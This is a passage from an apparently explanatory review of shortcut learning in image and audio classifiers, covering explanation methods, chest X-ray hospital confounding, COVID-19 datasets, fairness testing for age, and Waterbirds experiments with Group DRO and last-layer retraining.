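| Flat shapes, heatmaps | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| Flat shapes, training examples | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% |
| Flat shapes, concepts | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% |
| 3D shapes, heatmaps | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
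| 3D shapes, training examples | 67.5% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| 3D shapes, concepts | 59.5% | 72.0% | 56.9% |

Every kind of explanation carried some signal, and heatmaps of the 3D shapes carried an almost perfect one. This was true even for images that contained no cue and belonged to a class the cue had never marked, whose heatmaps look normal to a person. The concept method, which was a different technique from TCAV, did worst overall. It reads concepts from the model's activity, so it shows what the model encodes more than what it uses.

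These results are compatible with the failure of users in Adebayo and colleagues' study. Differences between training runs cannot explain the results, because the classifier was tested on models that were not used to train it. But its training data were labelled explanations from 140 models, trained with and without the same cue. Building such a classifier for a real model would require knowing the cue already, and anyone who knew it could add it to some images and see how the model's predictions change. Cardozo and colleagues show that explanations contain information about a shortcut, but leave open how a user could extract it for a cue that nobody has planted.

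### Describing the decisive sounds in words

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, take another approach and use software to propose the cue. They paired each of five target sounds with a context sound that accompanies it in some real recordings. For each pair, they trained one classifier on clips in which the target always came with its context sound and a clean one on clips without the context sound.

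The method splits a clip into 100-millisecond segments, masks different combinations of them, and estimates which segments matter most to the classifier's answer. It keeps the most important tenth and silences the rest. Six audio-language models, which take sound as input and produce text, describe what remains. A language model then takes each audio-language model's descriptions of 30 clips per class and extracts a list of five concepts that set the class apart. A concept counts if it appears in at least three of the six lists.

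| Target and context sound | Recall with context | Recall without | Concepts (lists out of six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | Laughter (5), applause (4) |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | Male speech (5), car engine (4) |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | Speaking (4), water splashing (3) |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | Bird chirping (4), continuous sound (3) |
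| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | Dog barking (6), sneezing (4), grunting (4), whimpering (4) |

Recall here is the average of the classifier's accuracy on target clips and its accuracy on non-target clips. It fell significantly without the context sound for every pair except dogs and clocks, so Bolaños and colleagues treat the other four as learned shortcuts. The method identified three of those context sounds by name but described the wind paired with birds only as a "continuous sound". The evidence for the bird shortcut is weaker than the 17.6-point drop suggests, because the clean bird classifier, which had no reason to rely on wind, also did better on the windy clips (84.5% against 76.2%). Those clips may be easier to classify.

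No clock appeared among the dog concepts, and no context sound appeared for any of the five clean classifiers. Bolaños and colleagues therefore report no false alarms, but their criterion was lenient. A clean classifier passed if its list included the target sound, whatever else was on it. The list for applause also contained "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion", and "beep" had more support than "applause". "Explosion" came from a burst of clapping that was misheard, and "beep" probably came from music cut short. Crowd noise was present in most of the clips and could be an unplanned shortcut. A user who didn't know that the classifier was clean would have had to investigate all three.

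### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a cue

A user can test a suspected cue by adding it to images or removing it, and TCAV can help when the cue is visible. If the cue is unknown, a person or an automated method first has to propose candidates, and longer lists produce more false alarms.

Concept vectors can help find shortcuts nobody has named if a computer tries enough concepts. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which entrants looked for four secret triggers, everyday objects that made a network give a particular wrong answer. Two of the five entries named all four. One of these made concept vectors from a long list of words, without example images, and picked out the concepts that affected the altered network but not an ordinary one. The entrants knew that triggers existed, and they had a clean network for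 comparison, which the buyer of a model usually lacks. In the contest's other task, which used known triggers, triggers that changed the style of the whole picture remained hard for people to recognise, much like the blurred background.

In these experiments, a method's failures are more likely than its successes to carry over to real models. Adebayo and colleagues' cue changed the answer at least 85% of the time, and the tag was a compact object away from the anatomy. A method that misses a blur under these conditions will probably miss a subtler one in practice, but a method that finds the tag may still miss a cue that the model uses only occasionally or one that lies on the object being classified. The user study is less conclusive because a quarter of the participants had no familiarity with machine learning, and a radiologist examining X-rays might notice things that the participants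 would not.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to propose cues, generates or edits images to test them, and revises its proposals when the scores do not fit. The paper tests the system on 130 artificial models, each an object detector whose score drops when a chosen attribute is missing. The system's descriptions predicted the models' scores less well when the dependence was weaker. When a model needed two attributes together, the system found both in 80% of cases, but when either one was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after the first. The system also reported that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, relies on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. Tests on generated images with and without crosswalks supported this.

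## Chest X-ray classifiers: detecting a shortcut with data from another hospital

The methods so far require a person or program to propose a cue, such as a tag or a crosswalk. A tester can also look for shortcuts without proposing a cue first, by running the model on data from another source, where the spurious correlation may not hold. Chest X-rays suit this approach because hospitals differ in their scanners, markers and patients, and several have published large collections of X-rays.

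### Pneumonia at three hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept a third collection, from Indiana University's patient care network, for testing. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

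The table gives the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did significantly worse at the other hospital. The model trained on data from both did about as well at each hospital as the model trained only there. Its AUC was much higher, 0.931, when images from both hospitals were pooled, because the pooled AUC also compares images across hospitals. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an AUC of 0.861 without using any information about the lungs. This ranking has only two possible scores, so its AUC is the average of the share of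 images with pneumonia that came from Mount Sinai (about 91%) and the share of images without pneumonia that came from the NIH (about 80%).

The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana is therefore due more to an inflated internal score than to a failure at the new site. The pooled model scored highest of the three models there, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the differences are uncertain.

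To use this shortcut, a network must recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do so, and it identified the hospital correctly for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. Erasing the token would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. They suspect that differences in scanning, image processing or compression also reveal the hospital.

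To test whether a pneumonia model uses this information, Zech and colleagues drew new samples of 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The second column below gives the AUC from ranking patients by hospital alone, calculated as above.

| Pneumonia at NIH / Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Network, both hospitals | Network, Indiana |
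|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly hospital and diagnosis were correlated, the better the networks did on internal images, but they did not improve on images from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict the diagnosis, because the researchers changed the correlation while keeping sample size and the overall rate of disease constant.

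The problem remains even when a model is trained and used at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

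### COVID-19 images from two collections

Early in the pandemic, many groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) recreated the typical design of these networks. Its dataset, like the one behind the PubMedCLIP classifier, combined positive images from a GitHub collection with negative images from the NIH. It had 408 positive images, gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images.

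In this design, the collection correlates perfectly with the diagnosis, which Janizek calls "worst-case confounding" in an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). Training a network to ignore which collection an image came from cannot help here, because the network would also have to ignore the diagnosis.

DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, hoping that images from one region would offer fewer shortcuts. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. They report AUCs above 0.99 when the test images came from the same dataset as the training images, but only 0.70 and 0.76 when they came from the other. Since guessing gives 0.5, the networks lost about half their advantage over guessing. The Valencia data did not solve the problem, perhaps because the negative images came from one hospital and the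 positive ones from several, over a different period.

The researchers checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks, which might be less prone to learning shortcuts, showed the same drop. The positive images in the two datasets might also have differed medically. A patient whose X-ray appears in a journal article probably has visible signs of disease, whereas many Valencia patients counted as positive because of a laboratory test and may have had normal lungs. The drop remained when the researchers counted only the Valencia images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

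### From the drop to the cue

The drop did not reveal what the networks had relied on, so DeGrave and colleagues turned to heatmaps. Their method compares an X-ray x with COVID-negative training images x′. It blends the two images in different proportions and records how strongly the output f reacts to each pixel i along the way:

φᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ,

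where α runs from 0 (only the comparison image) to 1 (only the X-ray). The values φᵢ add up to the difference between the output for x and the average output for the comparison images. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs. Others highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the published images, the image corners or the diaphragm, which radiologists do not usually examine for COVID-19.

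The second method generated counterfactuals by training one network, G, to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, and another, F, to do the reverse. Two more networks learned to tell generated images from real ones, which pushed G and F to produce realistic images. A penalty encouraged F(G(x)) to stay close to x, to discourage G from making unnecessary changes. G and F altered the cloudiness of the lungs, a genuine sign of disease, but also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders, which reflects how the patient was positioned.

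The generators learned how the two collections differ, which is not necessarily what a classifier uses. But the classifiers assigned the altered images to the opposite class, so the alterations must have included features they relied on. To find out which, the researchers edited individual features by hand. When they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one in a million to about even odds. The positive image's log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of nearly 99%. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the positive collection, raised the log odds from −11.24 to −4.77, still a probability below 1%.

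As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as the markers. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. The markers and the positioning clearly affected the answer, but the networks also used other evidence, some of it presumably from the lungs. *RoentMod* (2026) describes a newer generator that modifies chest X-rays to identify and correct shortcuts.

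### What a drop at a second hospital proves

A drop in performance at another hospital shows that a model does not transfer to the new data, but it does not prove that the model uses a shortcut. Suppose a model, using only the lungs, detects severe pneumonia with an AUC of 0.95 and mild pneumonia with an AUC of 0.70. Its AUC is 0.90 at a hospital where 80% of the pneumonia cases are severe and 0.75 at one where 20% are. Different labeling standards can cause a similar difference. Zech and colleagues counted a Mount Sinai image as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, a looser standard than the one used for the other two collections.

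A model's performance can also drop without a change of hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two datasets from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first, which had supplied its training data, and 0.67 on the second, which covered a longer period.

A stable score at a second hospital does not rule out a shortcut, since the same cue may work at both hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so the drain often appears in X-rays labelled with this condition. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a result from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who trained a network on NIH images. The network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 when a drain was present and 0.770 when it was not. Other researchers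 found the same pattern in CheXpert, a collection from a different hospital. Zech and colleagues point out that such a model might transfer well and still miss untreated patients arriving at an emergency department, because they do not have a drain yet.

DeGrave and colleagues raise the same concern about their own external scores. Networks could identify the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam with an AUC of at least 0.949 on both datasets, so either could be a shortcut that works on both. The researchers conclude that signs of disease account for only a minority of their models' performance. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the external score came from shared shortcuts.

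Developers can also examine the data before training a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each specialised in one image property to predict the COVID-19 label. Sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a widely used public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. A model trained on COVIDx may or may not use these cues. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images.

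### Changing how strongly a model encodes age

Age is harder to classify as a shortcut than a metal token, because it affects the risk of many diseases and so may be a legitimate basis for a prediction. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) therefore use a narrower definition, counting the use of age as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

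Their main example is a network that detects fluid around the lungs in NIH X-rays. They added a second output that predicts the patient's age from the same internal features. During training, they multiplied the age output's gradient by a chosen factor before it reached those features. A positive factor strengthens the encoding of age in the features, and a negative factor weakens it. They trained five models from different random starts for each of 25 factors, for a total of 125 models.

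They then froze each model's features and fitted a linear predictor of age to them. The lower its average error, the more age information the features contain. The error was 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age, 11.9 for the ordinary model, which has no age output, and 13.6 when guessing the average age for everyone.

Brown and colleagues fitted one logistic curve to the rate of correct detections by age and another to the rate of false alarms, and measured unfairness as the average of the two absolute slopes. A slope of 0.01 means the odds of a positive answer change by about 10.5% per decade of age, since e^0.1 ≈ 1.105. If the model uses age as a shortcut, unfairness should decrease as the age error increases, so the two should be negatively correlated across the models. They repeated the experiment on samples in which they had strengthened or removed the link between age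 and disease.

| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without fluid | Correlation of age error with unfairness | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 | < 0.001 |
| Balanced | Close to zero | 0.116 | 0.218 |

The experiment also shows that encoding alone reveals little. Among models with an age error of about nine years, those trained on balanced data changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age, while those trained on biased data changed by an average of 47%.

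In a classifier of skin conditions, Brown and colleagues found large differences in how well the model recognised acne at different ages. The model encoded age, and acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, but unfairness did not change reliably with how strongly the model encoded age (correlation −0.177, p = 0.075). They conclude that a shortcut is probably not the main cause, and suggest that acne may look different in older patients or that the labels may be worse. The result is less clear than their conclusion implies, because the correlation is not much weaker than the −0.224 they accept as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data.

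Shortcut testing requires training new models, 125 in this case, so a hospital with a frozen model and no training data cannot run it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the test detects whether a shortcut is present in a training setup but does not measure its strength.

*SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) runs up to 13 detection methods on a model's internal features, which takes less compute than retraining the model. It looks for information about sex, age or race that the diagnosis does not explain. Brown and colleagues' results show that finding such information in the features does not establish that the model uses it as a shortcut. Three of the 13 methods also reported a shortcut every time they were run on artificial data that contained none.

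### Locating a cue that people cannot see

Radiologists can see a token or a drain, but a network may recognise a patient's sex from features that nobody can point to. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, which looks for such cues by comparing the heatmaps of three models: the model under test, a model trained on the same task with data balanced by sex, and a model trained to predict sex.

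For every test image, OSCAR divides each model's heatmap into regions and ranks them by average relevance. It then takes the median rank of each region over all images, which gives one ranking per model. The models may rank regions similarly just because all of them focus on the chest. To remove this common part, OSCAR predicts the test model's ranks from those of the balanced model with a straight-line fit and keeps the errors, e_test. It does the same for the sex model to obtain e_sex. The score is the correlation

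ρ = corr(e_test, e_sex).

A high correlation means that the test model differs from the balanced model in the same regions as the sex model does. A map can show how much each region contributes to the correlation.

Achara and colleagues trained models on 10,000 CheXpert X-rays to detect fluid around the lungs. In 99.5% of these, the patient was either a woman with fluid or a man without it. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and the choice of regions. It fell to around zero as they increased the share of exceptions in the training data to 40%. On portraits in which blond hair went with being a woman, the correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97.

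The amount of information about sex in a model's features was again a poor indicator of its worst-group accuracy. For one network, a probe identified sex with an AUC of 0.924 from the biased model's features and 0.909 from the balanced model's, although the biased model had far lower worst-group accuracy. For the other network, the difference in AUC was larger (0.877 for the biased model and 0.758 for the balanced model).

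The maps highlighted the lower part of the face in the portraits, but in the X-rays the contributions were spread over much of the image, perhaps because breast tissue casts a broad shadow. Achara and colleagues tried to repair the models, without retraining them, by weakening the regions linked to sex and strengthening those linked to the task. For one network, worst-group accuracy on the portraits rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. The repair had few distinct regions to target in the X-rays, where worst-group accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.3% for one network and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% for the other.

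OSCAR's evidence is also indirect. Two models can focus on the same region for different reasons, and the method does not alter the region to test whether the prediction changes. It also assumes that the images are aligned, so that a region shows the same part of the body in every patient. Finally, someone has to suspect that the classifier uses sex as a shortcut and label the patients by sex, even though nobody has to see the cue in the images.

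### What each test required

| Test | Data | Access to the model | Additional training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second hospital | Labelled images from another source | Predictions | None |
| Heatmaps | Images to explain | Weights | None |
| Edits by hand | Images and a suspected cue | Predictions | None |
| Generated counterfactuals | Many images of both classes | Predictions | Image generators, about a week each on one graphics processor |
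| Shortcut testing | Training data, diagnoses and attribute labels | The right to retrain | A family of models, 125 in the main experiment |
| OSCAR | Training data balanced by the attribute, with labels for it | Weights | Two comparison models |

A hospital that buys a classifier can usually submit images and read the predictions, so it can test the model on its own patients' X-rays and on images it has edited by hand. Its own X-rays are the most relevant second source of data, but they must include enough patients with the disease. With the 39 pneumonia images from Indiana, the 95% confidence interval for the pooled model's AUC ran from 0.745 to 0.885, too wide to reveal a moderate drop.

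## Bird photographs with labelled backgrounds: preventing a shortcut and repairing one

The correlations in chest X-ray datasets come from the hospitals' patients and equipment. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) deliberately built a correlation into a dataset of bird photographs called Waterbirds. They knew the background of every image, so they could measure how far a method reduced a model's reliance on the background for each group of images. Researchers have since used Waterbirds to test methods for both preventing and repairing shortcuts.

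### Building the correlation

Sagawa and colleagues used a collection of bird photographs with an outline of each bird. They cut out the birds and pasted them onto photographs of either water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

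| Group | Training images | Test accuracy after standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 86.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 72.9% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 96.5% |

Kirichenko and colleagues list the same group sizes with the two kinds of bird swapped. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) measured these accuracies in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They used ResNet-50, a common image network, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet. In the test set, half of each class appears on each background. Some labels in the dataset are wrong (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*), so a difference of a point or two between good models means little.

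The low accuracy for waterbirds on land may be because the network relies on the background, or because it is worse at recognising waterbirds, which make up less than a quarter of the training images. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) separated these causes by training a smaller network, ResNet-18, on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of exceptions and testing it on the same birds against both backgrounds.

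| Exceptions in each class | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 84% | 83% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 74% | 90% |
| 5% | 99% | 78% | 46% | 91% |
| None | 99% | 34% | 22% | 94% |

With 50% exceptions, the background doesn't predict the class and barely affects accuracy. Accuracy is still about 14 points lower for waterbirds than for landbirds, so part of the gap in the original data is not due to a shortcut. With 5% exceptions, moving the same waterbirds from water to land lowers accuracy by 45 points, and only the background can explain that drop.

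A network can also use the bird as a shortcut for the background, so the background is not simply easier to learn than the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task and trained a network to recognise the background, with the bird as the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, but it rose to 93.1% when they removed the birds from the test images.

### Minimising the largest group loss

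Standard training counts each group in proportion to its size, so the waterbirds on land carry only about 1% of the weight. Sagawa and colleagues studied group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, which replaces the average with the largest group loss:

minimise over θ: max(L₁(θ), L₂(θ), L₃(θ), L₄(θ)),

where θ stands for the network's weights and L₁ to L₄ are the average losses in the four groups. Always training on the worst group alone would be one way to pursue this objective, but Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of that kind unstable. Theirs gives each group g a weight q_g and shifts the weights gradually towards groups with a high loss:

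new q_g = q_g · exp(η·L_g) / Σₕ qₕ · exp(η·Lₕ)

Here η is a step size, and the division makes the weights add up to one. The algorithm then adjusts θ to reduce the weighted loss Σ q_g·L_g and repeats both steps. For example, suppose all four weights start at 0.25 and η = 1.

| Group | Loss | exp(loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.16 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.4 | 1.49 | 0.21 |
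| Waterbirds on land | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.16 |

The 56 waterbirds on land now account for nearly half of the weight. Step sizes in practice are smaller, so the shift takes many steps. A group's weight keeps growing as long as its loss stays above those of the other groups. The extra bookkeeping adds less than 5% to the training time.

### Memorised exceptions

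A large network can memorise all 4,795 training images. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so minimising the largest group loss and minimising the average loss no longer favour different networks. The network can still use the background to classify most images and recognise the 56 waterbirds on land by incidental details that do not recur in the test set.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small artificial problem. Each example consists of a core feature, a spurious feature that is easier to learn, and 1,200 random numbers. A linear classifier used the spurious feature for the majority groups and the random numbers to memorise the minority examples. It classified minority-group examples correctly only when they were close to examples it had seen.

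Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried two ways to prevent memorisation. One was to increase the penalty λ‖θ‖² on the size of the network's weights by raising λ from its usual value of 0.0001 to 1. The other was to stop training after a single pass over the images. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| | Standard training: training set | Standard training: test set | Group DRO: training set | Group DRO: test set |
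|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Single pass | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

Under the usual settings, standard training and group DRO both fit every training image but do much worse on new images from the worst group. The penalty alone makes standard training worse, because the network can no longer fit every image and the average loss is lowest when it fits the exceptions poorly. Group DRO prevents this because it minimizes the largest group loss, which would then be the loss on the exceptions.

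Sagawa and colleagues conclude that Group DRO does no better than standard training when the network fits the training data perfectly. Both methods did score 41.1% on a second dataset, of portraits, but on Waterbirds Group DRO scored 17 points higher, even with a perfect fit. Perhaps the group weights still influence which of the many perfectly fitting networks training reaches.

Even with the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant that the developer chooses. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives the small group more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from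 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With C = 4, the adjustment was too large and performance on the large groups got worse.

### Reweighting and subsampling

Fixed weights are a simpler alternative. If each group's weight is inversely proportional to its size, one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues show that for convex losses, where every local minimum is a global minimum, some choice of weights always gives the same solution as Group DRO. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and for such losses they give a counterexample in which no weights produce that solution. Even when such weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the Group DRO problem.

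Subsampling discards images until every group is the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 56 images per group, or 224 in total, less than 5% of the training set. Idrissi and colleagues compared these methods. For each one, they tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate set of images for choosing between models.

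| Worst-group accuracy | Sagawa and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.7% | 85.5% |
| Reweighting | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| Subsampling | | 89.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 87.1% |

In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, the three methods that use group labels during training did not differ significantly on Waterbirds. Group DRO was clearly better on only one of their four datasets, a collection of sentence pairs. Subsampling was about seven times faster than Group DRO, and its results were stable over long training runs. In the artificial problem, reweighting needed careful early stopping because the example weights have no effect once the network has memorised the minority examples and their loss has fallen to zero. Subsampling leaves 224 images in which the background is not correlated with the bird type. The network can learn from so few images partly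 because it starts from pretrained weights.

The two results for standard training differ by more than 20 points. Idrissi and colleagues searched a wider range of settings and used group labels in the validation set to choose the best model. When they chose models by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell by an average of 15.6 points for standard training, 14.9 for Group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. On Waterbirds, using the labels for training as well as for choosing the model added at most 3.6 points.

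A developer who reports only that a new method beats standard training may therefore be measuring how little effort went into tuning the latter.

### Retraining the last layer

Prevention requires a new training run. Deep Feature Reweighting, Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer repair, starts from a network that has already had standard training. The last layer of that network takes a list of features z and computes a score w·z + b, whose sign determines whether the network predicts waterbird or landbird. The repair keeps the features and fits new values of w and b to a set of images with equal numbers from all four groups.

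For example, let z₁ be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let z₂ be +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. Suppose the original last layer computes z₁ + 2z₂. A waterbird on land gets 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. In the balanced set, z₂ matches the label only half the time, so the refitted layer puts its weight on z₁ and the same image gets a positive score.

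The scores of real networks are also roughly additive, even though these networks do not have one feature for the bird and one for the background. Kirichenko and colleagues gave a trained network the bird alone, the background alone and the combined image. The score for the combined image was close to the sum of the other two.

ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in this layer, and the balanced set contained only about 500 images, all from the validation set. With more features than images, a linear classifier can easily fit noise. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero, and averaged the weights from ten fits on different balanced samples. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9%. Worst-group accuracy was 74.9% before the repair, and Sagawa and colleagues report 91.4% for Group DRO. Average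 accuracy, weighted by the group sizes in the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Some loss is expected because the background does predict the class when the groups have those sizes.

Le and colleagues repeated the repair in their 2023 study and reported results for every group. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 92.6% for waterbirds on land and from 86.5% to 91.3% for landbirds on water. It fell by 4.0 points for landbirds on land and by 1.5 points for waterbirds on water.

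The comparison with Group DRO gives the repair a slight advantage, because a balanced set of 500 images contains about 125 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the whole training set. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced set from the training images instead, worst-group accuracy was 90.2%. Most of the gain therefore does not depend on the additional images, although the repair's small lead over Group DRO may depend on them.

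Hill and colleagues found that the repair works mostly because the groups in the new set are balanced. When the new set had the same imbalance as the training set, refitting the last layer brought no improvement over standard training. They had first suspected that standard training shrinks the features of each class towards a single point, determined mostly by the majority groups, and that fresh images undo the damage, but their experiments did not support this. Some variants appear to work without group labels, but their gains come mainly from weighting or sampling schemes that happen to balance the groups.

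### Where the bird features came from

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the fault lies in how the last layer weights the features, not in the features themselves. Their strongest evidence comes from a network trained without either minority group, so that the background alone was enough to classify every training image. Refitting the last layer on a balanced set raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%, which shows that the network had encoded the bird even though it didn't need to in training.

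Much of that encoding came from pretraining. A network pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, reached 88.7% with no further training on Waterbirds except a new last layer fitted on balanced images. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights instead, worst-group accuracy was 6.9% before the repair and only 53.9% after it. They attribute this to the training set, whose 4,795 images are too few to learn good features from scratch.

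Pretraining is not always necessary. On the portraits, with over 160,000 training images, a network that started from random weights improved from 39.8% to 85.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch to recognise handwritten digits whose colour correlated with their class. Without the correlation, its worst-group accuracy was 94.5%.

| How often the colour matched the class | Before repair | After repair |
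|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

The repair recovers most of the lost accuracy even when the original network got every answer wrong in at least one group. The remaining gap grows as the correlation gets stronger, which suggests that the features themselves get worse.

### Do the repaired networks still use the background?

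Le and colleagues tested in their 2025 study whether the repair removes features that respond to the background. For each neuron i in the layer just below the last, they computed a heatmap on 50 images and kept only its strongly highlighted area, bᵢⱼ for image j. They compared this area with a mask mⱼ that marks the background. The neuron's spurious score is the average share of the highlighted area that lies on the background:

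sᵢ = average over images j of (area of bᵢⱼ inside mⱼ) / (area of bᵢⱼ)

If a neuron's heatmap highlights 40 pixels and 30 of them are background, its score on that image is 0.75.

| | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 46% | 82% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| ViT-B/16 | 66% | 86% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Its heatmaps are more diffuse, so its scores are lower throughout. The repair set 52% of the last layer's weights to zero in ResNet-18 and 37% in the transformer, but it did not specifically remove the neurons that respond to the background. Le and colleagues conclude that the repair changes how the neurons work together and does not eliminate the spurious correlation.

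The first half of this conclusion is well supported, but the second depends on what "eliminate" means. A last layer can use a background neuron to cancel the background. Suppose neuron A responds to the bird plus the background, and neuron B to the background only. The difference A − B then depends only on the bird. Neuron B has the highest possible spurious score, yet without it the classifier could not ignore the background. The average score also counts every remaining neuron equally, regardless of its weight in the last layer. The score is based on heatmaps, which in Adebayo and colleagues' tests highlighted a tag even when a model's answers did not depend on it.

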